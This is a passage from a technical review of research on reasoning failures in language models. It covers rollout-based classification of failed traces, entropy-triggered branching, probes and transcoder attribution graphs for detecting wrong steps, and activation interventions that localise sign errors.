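The third trace is a different type from the first because of one successful rollout out of forty. Subhnil and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 so that one success in 16 rollouts (0.0625) does not make a trace recoverable, though one success in 8 (0.125) still does.

### How common each type is

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
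|---|---|---|
| Wrong traces | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Mid-trace failures | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Near misses | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Median position of the failure step in mid-trace failures | 70% of the way through | 75% of the way through |

A problem's topic is a weak predictor of the type of failure. Across the topics in DeepMath-103K, which supplied most of the problems, the share of the 4B model's failures that were capability gaps ranged only from 48% to 60%. A developer who knows that a model is weak at geometry therefore still doesn't know whether it can't solve the problems or solves them unreliably.

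Mid-trace failures vary in how close the model came to succeeding. In a subset of 9,364 from the 4B model, about a third never had a rollout rate above 25% at any tested point, so the model was unlikely to solve the problem at all. Only 18% had a rate above 75% at some point, compared with 59% of near misses. The best reachable value just before the failure step is also usually low, so a fall from 0.5 to 0, as in the first invented trace, is less typical than a smaller final drop.

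Some of the capability gaps may not reflect missing ability. The original attempts could use about 16,000 tokens, but Subhnil and colleagues capped each rollout at 4,096, so a problem that takes 8,000 tokens of working would look impossible from step 0. Also, 47% of the 4B model's wrong traces came from problems whose answer is yes, no or a letter. A model that was guessing on a yes-or-no question would succeed about half the time, so eight failures out of eight suggest that it holds a consistent wrong belief or that the marking is wrong. Correcting the known marking errors changed the shares by at most 0.6 percentage points. Correct guesses could also hide real capability gaps, because a rollout that guesses "yes" correctly counts as a success even if its argument is bad.

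### How noisy the labels are, and what they cost

With 8 independent rollouts, a point with a true continuation value of 0.2 has a 17% chance of producing no successes, and so looking unrecoverable. A point with a true value of 0.05, which is below the threshold, has a 34% chance of producing at least one success.

Taking a maximum over many points makes the second kind of error worse. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of success from every point in a trace, and a researcher tests 12 points with 8 rollouts each. The trace is a capability gap by definition, but there is an 86% chance that at least one of the 96 rollouts succeeds, which is enough to give the trace another label. Lucky successes also move the failure step later, never earlier. Subhnil and colleagues reduced the problem by retesting some points, including over 70% of the failure steps, with 16 rollouts.

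The labels still contain some noise. Agreement with a more heavily sampled reference was 0.638 with 8 rollouts and 0.754 with 16. There is also a smaller collection of labels based on 4 to 8 rollouts per point. Of the traces labeled mid-trace failures there, 815 are also in the main collection, where 84 of them (10.3%) have a different label, nearly always capability gap. Both collections use the same definitions and the same model, so this disagreement comes from sampling alone.

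Labelling failures this way takes a lot of computation. A trace of 20 steps has at least 8,000 tokens. Testing it at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then at every second step takes 96 rollouts, or up to 393,000 tokens, to label one wrong answer. Those rollouts would be enough for six GRPO groups of 16 attempts. A search that tested only the points it needed used 6.6 points per trace on average, and landed within two steps of the labelled failure step in 80.4% of cases. Subhnil and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether probes, small classifiers that read the model's hidden states, could replace rollouts.

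### Early mistakes and spikes of uncertainty

Another way to locate a failure is to find the first mistake. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, on problems from AIME and the easier AMC competition. They split each trace at blank lines and used Gemini 3 Pro to mark each segment as valid or invalid. People checked the quality of the labels. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the trace. The model then tended to continue at length, reasoning coherently from the false step.

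The model was also less certain at these switches. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to possible next token i. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens have a 50% chance each, and about 0.06 when one has 99% and the other 1%. Average entropy spiked in the segment where the reasoning first went wrong, and was higher in invalid segments generally.

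Zhu and colleagues built a method called GUARD on this finding. It changes how the model generates text and leaves the weights alone:

1. At the start of each new segment, GUARD checks whether the entropy of the next token is above the 90th percentile for the trace so far.
2. If it is, the model writes three continuations of up to 200 tokens. One is its ordinary continuation, one starts with "Wait," and one starts with "Let me reconsider:".
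3. GUARD keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the others.
4. Once less than 20% of the 10,000-token budget remains, the branching stops. If the model then writes "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning and makes it answer.

The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and code, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
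|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 36.2% (6,600) | 51.3% (6,000) | 61.8% (6,600) |
| Majority vote of four attempts | 42.6% (24,400) | 53.4% (21,800) | 63.1% (21,800) |
| GUARD | 45.0% (7,300) | 59.8% (6,700) | 71.3% (7,500) |

GUARD beats the vote with about a third of the tokens, but it's doubtful that the benefit comes from locating errors. Without the cut-off in the last stage, the 7B model's accuracy falls to 53.0%, only 1.7 points above ordinary generation. A trace that runs out of budget gives no answer, so forcing an answer in time helps whether or not the method has found any error. Zhu and colleagues didn't test the cut-off by itself or branching at random points, the natural matched control for the entropy trigger.

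### Committed failures and persistent uncertainty

If entropy marks the moment of failure, it might also indicate the kind of failure. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose two kinds. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the text it writes afterwards adds little information about whether it will fail. In a failure of persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach, so the signs of failure accumulate until the end.

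They computed entropy and four related measures over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace and over the whole trace, then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from each. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier catches most failures with few false alarms. For Gemma-4-31B on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the first 256 tokens scored 0.430 and the full trace 0.374, so this model–dataset pair counts as committed. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, the first 400 tokens scored 0.797 and the full trace 0.821, which counts as persistent. Of 23 such pairs, some split by difficulty, 14 were committed and 9 persistent.

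The evidence for two distinct kinds of failure is weak. Thoria and colleagues report that all 14 committed pairs show the predicted advantage for an early window, but a pair only counts as committed if it has that advantage. Choosing the best of several windows also favours the early ones, since one of them will often beat the full trace by luck. The pooled advantage is only 0.013, and for most of the 14 pairs the confidence interval includes zero. The labels also describe a model's failures on a whole dataset, so they can't be used to sort individual traces for training.

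Three models answered each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 15 times. Agreement among the 15 answers predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the uncertainty measures from a single attempt. One of the models, Gemma-4-31B, was a committed case. If its failures had mostly been the same wrong answer every time, agreement should have predicted them poorly, but it still did much better than the uncertainty measures.

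### Predicting which intervention will work

Learning from a failed attempt might work better than simply retrying if the attempt showed what to do differently. Islah, Abbes and colleagues tested this in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and two other small models. The tasks were GSM8K, GPQA and CruxEval, in which a model predicts the inputs and outputs of short programs.

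They compared retrying with two kinds of intervention. One raises the temperature at a suspicious point in the trace, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible next tokens but never changes their ranking. The other mixes in the scores of the model's ancestor, the version from before its reasoning training, weighting the trained model 0.7 and the ancestor 0.3. This can change the ranking. If the trained model scores "24" one point above "12", and the ancestor scores "12" three points above "24", then "12" scores higher in the mixture by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. The mixing can happen at the suspicious point, at a random point, or throughout the trace.

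Three features of the failed attempts decide which intervention to use:

- Spread is the share of tokens at which the trained model favoured its choice unusually strongly compared with the ancestor. If spread is the dominant feature, the rule mixes everywhere.
- Concentration is the peak of that signal divided by its average. If it dominates, the rule mixes at the peak.
- The third feature measures how much a change of temperature could shift the probabilities at the peak. If it dominates, the rule raises the temperature there.

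On all 1,423 failed problems, this rule rescued 37.3% and a plain retry rescued 37.2%. The paper's main claim concerns a subset of 528 "Steerable-Hard" problems, where the rule raised the rescue rate from 16.3% to 28.5%. But a problem is in this subset only if retrying fails at least half the time and some intervention does at least 5 points better, so identifying the subset requires running the interventions first. Selecting problems on which retrying did badly also biases the comparison against retrying. On the other problems, the rule did 7.2 points worse than retrying, which cancels the gain.

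The features carry some information about whether a retry will work. Islah and colleagues used them to sort failures into four clusters, and retrying succeeded on 39.6% of failures in one cluster and 65.1% in another. However, about 80% of the first cluster came from two small models on GPQA, while the second drew heavily on GSM8K, which is far easier, so the features may largely reflect benchmark difficulty. They can also distinguish models trained by imitation from models trained by reinforcement learning, with 12 of 14 model-task pairs classified correctly, compared with 9 for always guessing the more common type.

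### Early mistakes or late loss of recovery

These findings seem to conflict on when reasoning fails. Zhu and colleagues put most first mistakes in the first 30% of the trace, and two other papers also report early failures. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) classifies 89% of 484 wrong traces by four open models as an early deviation followed by coherent but wrong reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracy 40% lower when the first step is wrong, though harder problems probably produce both more wrong first steps and more wrong answers, so the wrong step may cause only part of the drop. Subhnil and colleagues, however, find that the median failure step comes 70% to 75% of the way through.

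The studies conflict largely because they measure different events. A mistake is the first false statement, and the failure step is the point after which the model no longer recovers. In the divisibility example, a model that mistakenly claims the common multiples are the multiples of 24 might still list a few of them and notice that 12 is missing. It reaches the failure step only when it has stopped checking. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that models often recover from mistakes. Only 33.5% of early errors carried through to the answer, compared with 27.4% of errors in the middle of a trace and 22.5% of late ones, although task difficulty mattered more than position.

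The late median also covers only mid-trace failures, which are under 40% of wrong traces. Capability gaps have their failure step at 0, so more than half of all wrong traces in the same data were beyond recovery before the model had written anything. The results of Zhu and colleagues fit with this. They restarted failed traces from the last valid segment, just before the first mistake, and found at least one correct continuation for only a little over 20% of them. In most of the others, the model seems to have been unable to finish the problem even from a sound beginning.

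The measurements may exaggerate the remaining gap between the first mistake and the failure step. Lucky rollouts make failure steps look later, as explained above. The 4,096-token cap could have a similar effect, because rollouts from early points have more work left and are more likely to run out of tokens. Some early failures would then count as capability gaps, leaving mainly late failures in the mid-trace group. First mistakes also look earlier as a share of the trace when the model writes at length after them. To settle the question, someone would have to label both the first mistake and the failure step on the same traces, with enough tokens and rollouts at each point.

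### What each type suggests for training

Capability gaps give GRPO almost no signal, so fixing them seems to require the easier problems, worked solutions or hints mentioned earlier. Before trying any of these, a developer should check whether the model just needs more tokens.

Near misses need less intervention. The model already succeeds on many attempts, so groups contain both successes and failures for GRPO to compare. Since most near misses come from traces that had a good chance of success at some point, fixing them would mainly make the model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

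For mid-trace failures, the failure step suggests where to start new training attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 97% of the time. In 78% of groups of 8 attempts, every attempt will be correct and the model will learn nothing. If the attempts start instead from a point in a failed trace where the continuation value is 0.5, over 99% of groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains models from failed partial traces in this way. But many mid-trace failures never had much chance of success, and these may need the same remedy as capability gaps.

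All of this is inferred from the definitions, since Subhnil and colleagues did not train a model on their labels. A direct test would compare treatments matched to each type of failure with the same treatments assigned at random. The matched treatments would also have to beat ordinary training that uses the labelling rollouts for extra attempts instead.

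## Detecting failures from the model's internal activity

Labelling a single failed trace with rollouts can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. Using hidden states takes much less computation, because the model has already produced them by the time it answers. If they contained a reliable sign of what went wrong, a developer could diagnose every failure in a training run with little extra computation.

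Researchers have tried to use a model's internal activity to detect wrong answers or steps, to locate the step where a trace went wrong, and to explain errors by identifying the computation inside the model that produced them. Detection works moderately well, though sometimes only slightly better than a classifier that uses only the text. Locating errors works much less well, and the main attempt at explaining them is based on two worked examples.

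### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a trace from the model's hidden states. To train one, researchers run the model on problems with known answers, save the hidden states at a chosen layer and token position, and label each one according to whether the attempt succeeded. The simplest kind of probe gives every number in the hidden state h a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

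P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model doesn't change. Researchers then test the probe on problems that weren't in its training data.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of wrong traces that the probe flags against the share of correct traces that it flags, at each cutoff for flagging. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three wrong traces suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two correct traces scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong trace scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong trace and a correct one,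 so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC only measures ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most errors at a particular cutoff, and if errors are rare, most of its alarms can be false.

### Detecting a wrong answer

Subhnil and colleagues trained a "confidence probe" on their 144,000 traces from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The probe takes hidden states from two neighbouring layers at one token per step, combines the steps with a small network, and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. On new problems, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models.

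They also trained a classifier on eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears, and how many sentences there are. This classifier had no access to hidden states, and it scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The probe's advantage is statistically significant but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set beforehand for concluding that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Many papers on probes have no text baseline this strong, and without one a score of 0.81 would have looked like good evidence that the model internally represents whether it is wrong.

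*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a better result for probes. In a study of nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.95, 0.20 above detection from the text. That puts text-only detection at about 0.75, close to what Subhnil and colleagues found, so the two studies mainly disagree about how much the hidden states add. The different models and problems may fully explain the disagreement. But an indexing error also handicapped the confidence probe. It read each step up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the traces, the reading for the final step came from an earlier one. Nobody has rerun the experiment with the right positions.

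The linear probe already scored 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error had appeared in the text, so it probably detects how difficult the problem is for the model rather than a particular mistake. That could help a developer choose problems but would not show what the model gets wrong. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) finds that, before the model answers, the hidden states of its late reasoning steps predict whether the answer will be correct.

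### Which failures the probe misses

The table shows the share of wrong traces that the confidence probe missed, meaning it gave them at least a 50% chance of being correct.

| Type of failure | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| Mid-trace failure | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

The miss rates are high partly because at least 80% of all traces were correct, so the probe puts the chance of success below 50% only when there is strong evidence of failure. Its probabilities were accurate on average, but average accuracy is a poor measure of how well it detects failures. A developer could catch more failures by raising the cutoff, but would also get more false alarms.

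Near misses, where another attempt would often succeed, are the easiest failures to catch. The probe is more confident about traces that had become unrecoverable. Much of this difference comes from other properties of the traces. Subhnil and colleagues controlled for trace length, difficulty, answer position and the best chance of success reachable from the start. The gap between mid-trace failures and near misses then shrank from 35 percentage points to 12.5 for the 8B model, and from 22 to 3.7 for the 4B model.

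A flag from the probe is also weak evidence of which type of failure occurred. At 8B, the probe catches near misses at more than twice the rate of other failures, but near misses are so rare that they would make up only about a fifth of the wrong traces it flags.

A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the pattern. Given one mid-trace failure and one near miss from the 8B model, the confidence probe rated the mid-trace failure as more likely to be correct 76% of the time. The second probe, which was trained on rollout rates from the wrong traces, did so 40% of the time. For the 4B model, the figures were 67% and 36%. Subhnil and colleagues think the second ordering comes from the training target. By definition, a near miss has a rollout rate above the threshold at the last point tested and a mid-trace failure does not, so a probe trained to predict those rates will tend to score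 near misses higher. The probes also differed in other ways, including how they weighted the steps and how long they were trained, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the result of sorting failures by a probe's confidence will probably depend on how the probe was trained.

### Locating the failure step

In mid-trace failures, the failure step usually comes late, so a rule that uses only the length of the trace is a surprisingly strong baseline. For a trace of L steps, the rule predicts step f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number, where researchers fit the fraction f on other traces. With f = 0.75, it would predict step 15 in a trace of 21 steps.

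Subhnil and colleagues counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the labelled failure step.

| Test set | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2,289 failures | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, 818 failures from a separate set of rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, about 2,900 failures per run | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The 4B probe learned to predict the failure step directly, using the hidden states of the whole finished trace. It trained on almost 9,000 labelled mid-trace failures but didn't beat the length rule in any of 10 runs on the larger test set. The 8B probe learned from rollout rates and did worse than the rule in all five runs. A similar 4B probe was poor even at estimating the rollout rates, with an average error of 0.123, compared with 0.104 for guessing zero every time.

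Some results suggest that the hidden states contain useful information. An average of five 4B probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points, although weighting one training objective differently gave a gain of 1.7 points, which could be chance. In each run, about a third of the failures were located by the probe or the rule but not both. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noise in the rollout labels hides most of what the probes have learned. The misplaced readings could also have hurt, since reading the wrong part of the trace makes it harder for a probe to identify which part failed.

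### Why the start of a trace may not determine the label

Whether a step is the failure step depends on what happens after it. A probe that runs while the model is still writing may therefore be unable to identify that step, because the hidden states so far may not determine what happens next.

Suppose a trace is recoverable until the model makes a mistake in step 5. The model then has a 10% chance of noticing the mistake in step 6. If it notices, it has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, and otherwise it has no chance. The continuation value after step 5 is therefore 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1. Now suppose two wrong traces are identical through step 5. In one, the model never notices the mistake, so step 5 is the failure step. In the other, it notices in step 6 but makes a mistake in step 9 that it doesn't recover from, so step 9 is the failure step. The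 same text produces the same hidden states, so a probe given only the first five steps must give the same output for both traces and can't be right about both.

Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that the best reachable value can be predicted exactly from a partial trace only if it has no remaining variance once that trace is known. A probe could still learn the average outcome, which might be good enough in practice. The argument also doesn't explain the results in the table, because those probes read finished traces, which include the later steps.

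### Locating the first wrong step

Another target is the first wrong step, which a live probe has a better chance of finding because a step's validity depends only on the problem and the text so far. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) try to locate this step by looking for a sudden change in the path that hidden states follow from step to step. They average the hidden states within each step, then build two detectors.

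The "teacher" uses labels that say which steps are correct. It measures each step relative to the correct steps of the same trace, and looks along the directions in which first errors differ most from correct steps. If correct steps have mean μ₀ and covariance C₀, and first errors have mean μ₁ and covariance C₁, these directions are the leading eigenvectors of

M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − αC₀

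The first two terms favour directions in which errors lie far from correct steps. The last term, with strength α, removes directions in which correct steps vary a lot, for instance because the topic changes. A small classifier then classifies each step using the position, speed and direction of the movement. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores from raw hidden states without labels, so only the student could work on new traces.

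Both detectors beat methods based on entropy, probes and attention when the test data resembled the training data. When the model or dataset changed, the teacher's performance remained stable but the student's collapsed. The teacher's stability means little, since it receives the labels of the traces it is judging. Alvarez and Baheri also note that no method based on the geometry of hidden states can detect a mistake when those states look like the ones in correct reasoning.

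*REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. It averages the hidden states over each trace at each layer, then computes the distance from each wrong trace to its five nearest neighbours among the correct traces. In all 27 combinations of model and task, wrong traces were further from the correct traces than correct traces were from each other, by 21% to 73%. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the average distance was 33.4 for wrong traces and 25.2 for correct ones.

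*REMA* also reports a "divergence point" for each error, which is the first layer of the network where the distance exceeds the average for correct traces by two standard deviations. This doesn't show which reasoning step went wrong, because averaging over the trace removes that information. Subhnil and colleagues tried a related distance score on individual steps, comparing them with correct traces of the same problem. Its AUROC for identifying the failure step was about 0.55, worse than a score based only on how late the step came.

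Also, some of *REMA*'s errors are probably not reasoning errors. *REMA* counted an answer as correct only if its text matched the reference exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, and Qwen3-4B scored 22.3% on GSM8K. The same model, with its thinking mode on, got about 80% of attempts right on the much harder problems of Subhnil and colleagues. Many of the errors may therefore be correct answers in the wrong format, and the distance may partly measure format. Li and colleagues also conclude that errors stray further on harder tasks, but they report a correlation of +0.598 between accuracy and relative distance, which means that errors tend to stray further on easier tasks.

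### Mapping the computation behind a step

A probe outputs a score, which doesn't show what the model was computing. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) try to examine the computation itself. Their method, developed at Meta, is called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that writes out its working but has no special reasoning training. CRV has four stages.

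1. *Replace internal blocks with transcoders.* Each layer of the model contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at one position. The individual numbers in these blocks are hard to interpret, because each one takes part in many unrelated computations. A transcoder is a substitute for the feed-forward block that learns to produce roughly the same output through a much larger set of units, called features, few of which are active at once. Here each transcoder has 131,072 features, with at most 128 active at any token. With so few active, researchers can often work out what one responds to, such as multiplication.

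2. *Build an attribution graph for each step.* The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. An edge between two nodes shows how strongly one influenced the other. An algorithm starts from the predicted tokens at the end of the step and works backwards along the strongest influences.

3. *Summarise the graph in numbers.* After removing the weakest parts, which contribute about 20% of the influence, the researchers compute a fixed list of statistics. Some describe the graph as a whole, such as the number of active features and the entropy of the next token. Some describe how active and influential the features are, and in which layers. The rest describe the graph's shape, such as how densely connected it is and how short a path leads from the question to the output.

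4. *Classify the step.* A gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, uses these statistics to predict whether the step is wrong.

The researchers tested CRV on steps from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. For the first two, they kept a label only if a program and a judge model (Llama 3.3 70B) agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the judge alone. In a check on about 700 Boolean and arithmetic steps, people agreed with the judge 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.26. Most disagreements concerned steps after the first error, so the researchers discarded all steps after that point.

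### How well the graphs reveal errors

The table compares CRV with the best of ten baselines on each measure. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average precision as the cutoff for flagging a step varies. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of all steps that are wrong.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
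|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUPR, CRV | 1.0% | 28.9% | 14.3% |
| AUPR, best baseline | 0.4% | 5.6% | 10.8% |

CRV scores highest in every comparison, and its lead in AUPR is largest on arithmetic. Even on arithmetic, where its AUROC is 0.925, it is not a good filter. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it has to flag 37.1% of the correct ones. Of 100,000 steps, about 1,200 would be wrong and CRV would catch 1,140 of them, but it would also flag about 36,600 correct steps, so only 3% of the flagged steps would be wrong. A training set built from the flagged steps would therefore contain mostly correct ones. A stricter cutoff would improve precision but miss more errors. On Boolean expressions, precision is very low at almost any cutoff, and the test set contains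 only about 50 wrong steps.

The baselines were also weak. The two probes scored between 0.52 and 0.56, barely above chance, and on Boolean expressions and GSM8K they did best on layer 0, which holds the token embeddings before the model has computed anything. Probes have done better elsewhere, so these two were probably poor. The other eight baselines, unlike CRV, aren't trained on labelled errors. Zhao and colleagues didn't include a classifier trained on text features, the baseline that came very close to matching the confidence probe.

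It is unclear how much the graph's structure contributes. When the researchers removed the statistics about its shape, AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the statistics about individual features lowered it to 0.883, so most of the signal seems to come from which features are active and how strongly.

The next table shows the AUROC when the classifier trains on one task and judges another.

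| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

Only one transfer, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beats the best baseline. The classifier trained on Boolean expressions does worse than chance on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways inside the model. A single classifier can learn all three tasks, but it needs labelled errors from each. CRV therefore can't yet find errors in a domain where nobody has labelled any, which is where a developer would most want a diagnosis.

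Transcoders may also help identify types of failure. Subhnil and colleagues used transcoder features from one wrong trace per problem to predict whether the failure was a capability gap or a mid-trace failure. For the 8B model, the AUROC was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline that didn't use internal activity. For the 4B model, it was 0.667 compared with 0.618, an improvement just short of the 0.05 margin. The same classifier did worse than the baseline for both models when it used ordinary hidden states. The transcoder result is the best so far for telling these types apart without rollouts, but it is still too weak to label individual traces reliably. Transcoders also give the classifier 40 to 64 times as many inputs as hidden states do, and nobody has tested whether a random expansion of the same size would do as well.

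### Switching off a multiplication feature

Zhao and colleagues also used CRV to explain and correct an error. The model had to evaluate 7*((5+9)+7), which is 7 × 21 = 147. It correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. CRV flagged the multiplication as the wrong step. The flag was based on an unusually high activation in a late layer, which the researchers traced to a single feature in the last layer associated with multiplication.

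They reran the model up to the point of failure and set that feature to zero. The model now wrote 14 + 7 = 21 as its second step, then 7 × 21 = 147.

This shows that the feature influenced what the model did next in this trace. We can't conclude that from a probe's score alone, because a signal may accompany an error without causing it. For example, *Hidden Error Awareness* describes four interventions based on a highly accurate signal, and none of them fixed the errors.

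But a feature in the last layer is very close to the output. Switching it off may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely, so that the model produced "Add" instead, which happened to be right. Forbidding the word might have had the same effect. The intervention doesn't explain why the model was about to multiply before it had finished the brackets. The model also gets 94.8% of expressions with three operations right, so another attempt would probably have fixed this error, and almost any disturbance at that point might have done so too.

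In a second case, the model had to evaluate −(5+(4*9)). It reached 41 correctly, then misread the minus sign and subtracted 41 from −1 to get −42. This time the researchers had to strengthen a multiplication feature rather than weaken it, and the model then multiplied −1 by 41 to get −41. They knew which change to make in each example because they knew the right answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the interventions as a proof of concept and don't report how many other errors they tried to fix. To show that CRV can explain errors in general, they would need to choose the intervention by a fixed rule, apply it to many new errors, and compare the results with those of retrying without an intervention and of switching off random, equally active features. They would also need to check how often the same intervention makes a correct trace wrong.

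## Correcting errors by changing the model's activations

Zhao and colleagues corrected an arithmetic error by switching off one feature, but a couple of chosen examples can't show that they understood the errors. Other researchers have changed activations in hundreds of wrong solutions and counted the results. They can often change what a model writes, but fixing wrong answers without spoiling right ones is much harder, because the activations they change usually determine which answer the model gives, whether or not it is correct.

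### What an intervention can test

Intervening on a model tests a diagnosis more strictly than a probe's score does, because a signal that only correlates with an error can still predict it well. If a component causes an error, changing it should change the output in a predictable way, and this is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes testing each stage of a model's operation like this. A researcher can present the same text as different tokens, change an activation at a chosen layer, keep the model's scores fixed but pick the next token differently, or edit the reasoning trace. The system's sensitivity to an intervention is

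Δ = error rate without the intervention − error rate with it

Suppose a model gets 40% of divisibility problems wrong, but only 10% wrong when someone inserts the correct common multiple into its trace. Δ is then 0.3. The model may still have failed because it misread the question, and the inserted multiple may have helped by completing part of the solution. Boman therefore treats a positive Δ as evidence that the stage matters, but not as proof that the error began there. Inserting a wrong number, or irrelevant text of the same length, would help distinguish these explanations. Boman has not yet published experiments.

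Researchers change activations in three main ways:

- Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual form, which takes an activation from a run that gives the right answer and puts it into a run that fails. If the answer is then right, the activation carried information the model needed.
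- Steering pushes an activation along a chosen direction, such as the average difference between two kinds of run.

Patching can be a stricter test than editing the trace. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lookup tasks of two to six steps and tested whether the answer depended on the intermediate results the model had written. Editing the text suggested that it did in 88.2% of cases, 11.4 percentage points more than patching the activations at the same place and leaving the text unchanged.

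Patching can also help separate the stages at which a model fails. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies models that have to recall a value stated earlier in the text, and distinguishes failing to start an answer from answering with the wrong value. In three model families, late attention blocks tended to restore the right value, while late feed-forward blocks tended to corrupt it.

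### Finding the layers that write a minus sign

The most thorough study of this kind is by the people who built LinAlg-Bench. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, examine solutions in which a model writes one wrong sign and otherwise calculates correctly. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B had to find a 4×4 determinant whose value is 83. It expanded along the top row and wrote

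det(A) = −3·det(A₁₁) − (−4)·det(A₁₂) − (−4)·det(A₁₃) − (−3)·det(A₁₄)

where A₁ⱼ is the 3×3 matrix left after deleting row 1 and column j. The signs between the terms should alternate, so the sign before the A₁₃ term should be a plus. Since det(A₁₃) is 30, that term should contribute −120, but Qwen counted it as +120. It then correctly added 345 − 160 + 120 + 18 and answered 323.

Agarwal and colleagues collected 3,253 correct and incorrect solutions from five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. The problems involved either determinants or integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is used. They used 1,000 solutions to choose which layers to study and set aside the other 2,253 for testing. In each experiment, they replayed the model's own solution up to the token before the sign and measured which sign the model would write next.

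Each layer of a model adds its output to a running total, and the model converts the final total into scores, called logits, for every possible next token. A token that leads another by 2 logits is about 7 times as likely. A technique called the logit lens applies the final conversion after every layer, as though the model had to answer at that point. The researchers used it to track the lead of the sign the model went on to write.

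In the example, the minus already had a lead of 4.82 before the first layer, probably because a minus often follows the preceding token in Qwen's training text. The lead disappeared in the middle layers and didn't return for good until 95% of the way through the network. Across the five models and two tasks, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the wrong signs that were clearly readable with the lens. For most correct signs, the lead also peaked late.

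The model may compute the sign before the late peak. The logit lens can read only information already in the form of output tokens, so it would miss a sign that an earlier layer computed in some other form for later layers to translate.

To see which layers produce the lead, the researchers measured how much each one adds to it directly. The main contributions came from feed-forward blocks in a few late layers, which behaved in two ways:

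- An amplifier supports whichever sign the model is writing. When Llama-3.3-70B writes a plus in a correct determinant solution, layer 79 adds an average of 3.38 logits to the plus.
- A stamp pushes the same sign every time. When Qwen correctly writes a plus, layer 75 still adds an average of 1.02 logits to the minus. Qwen usually gets these cases right because another layer, 77, pushes strongly the other way.

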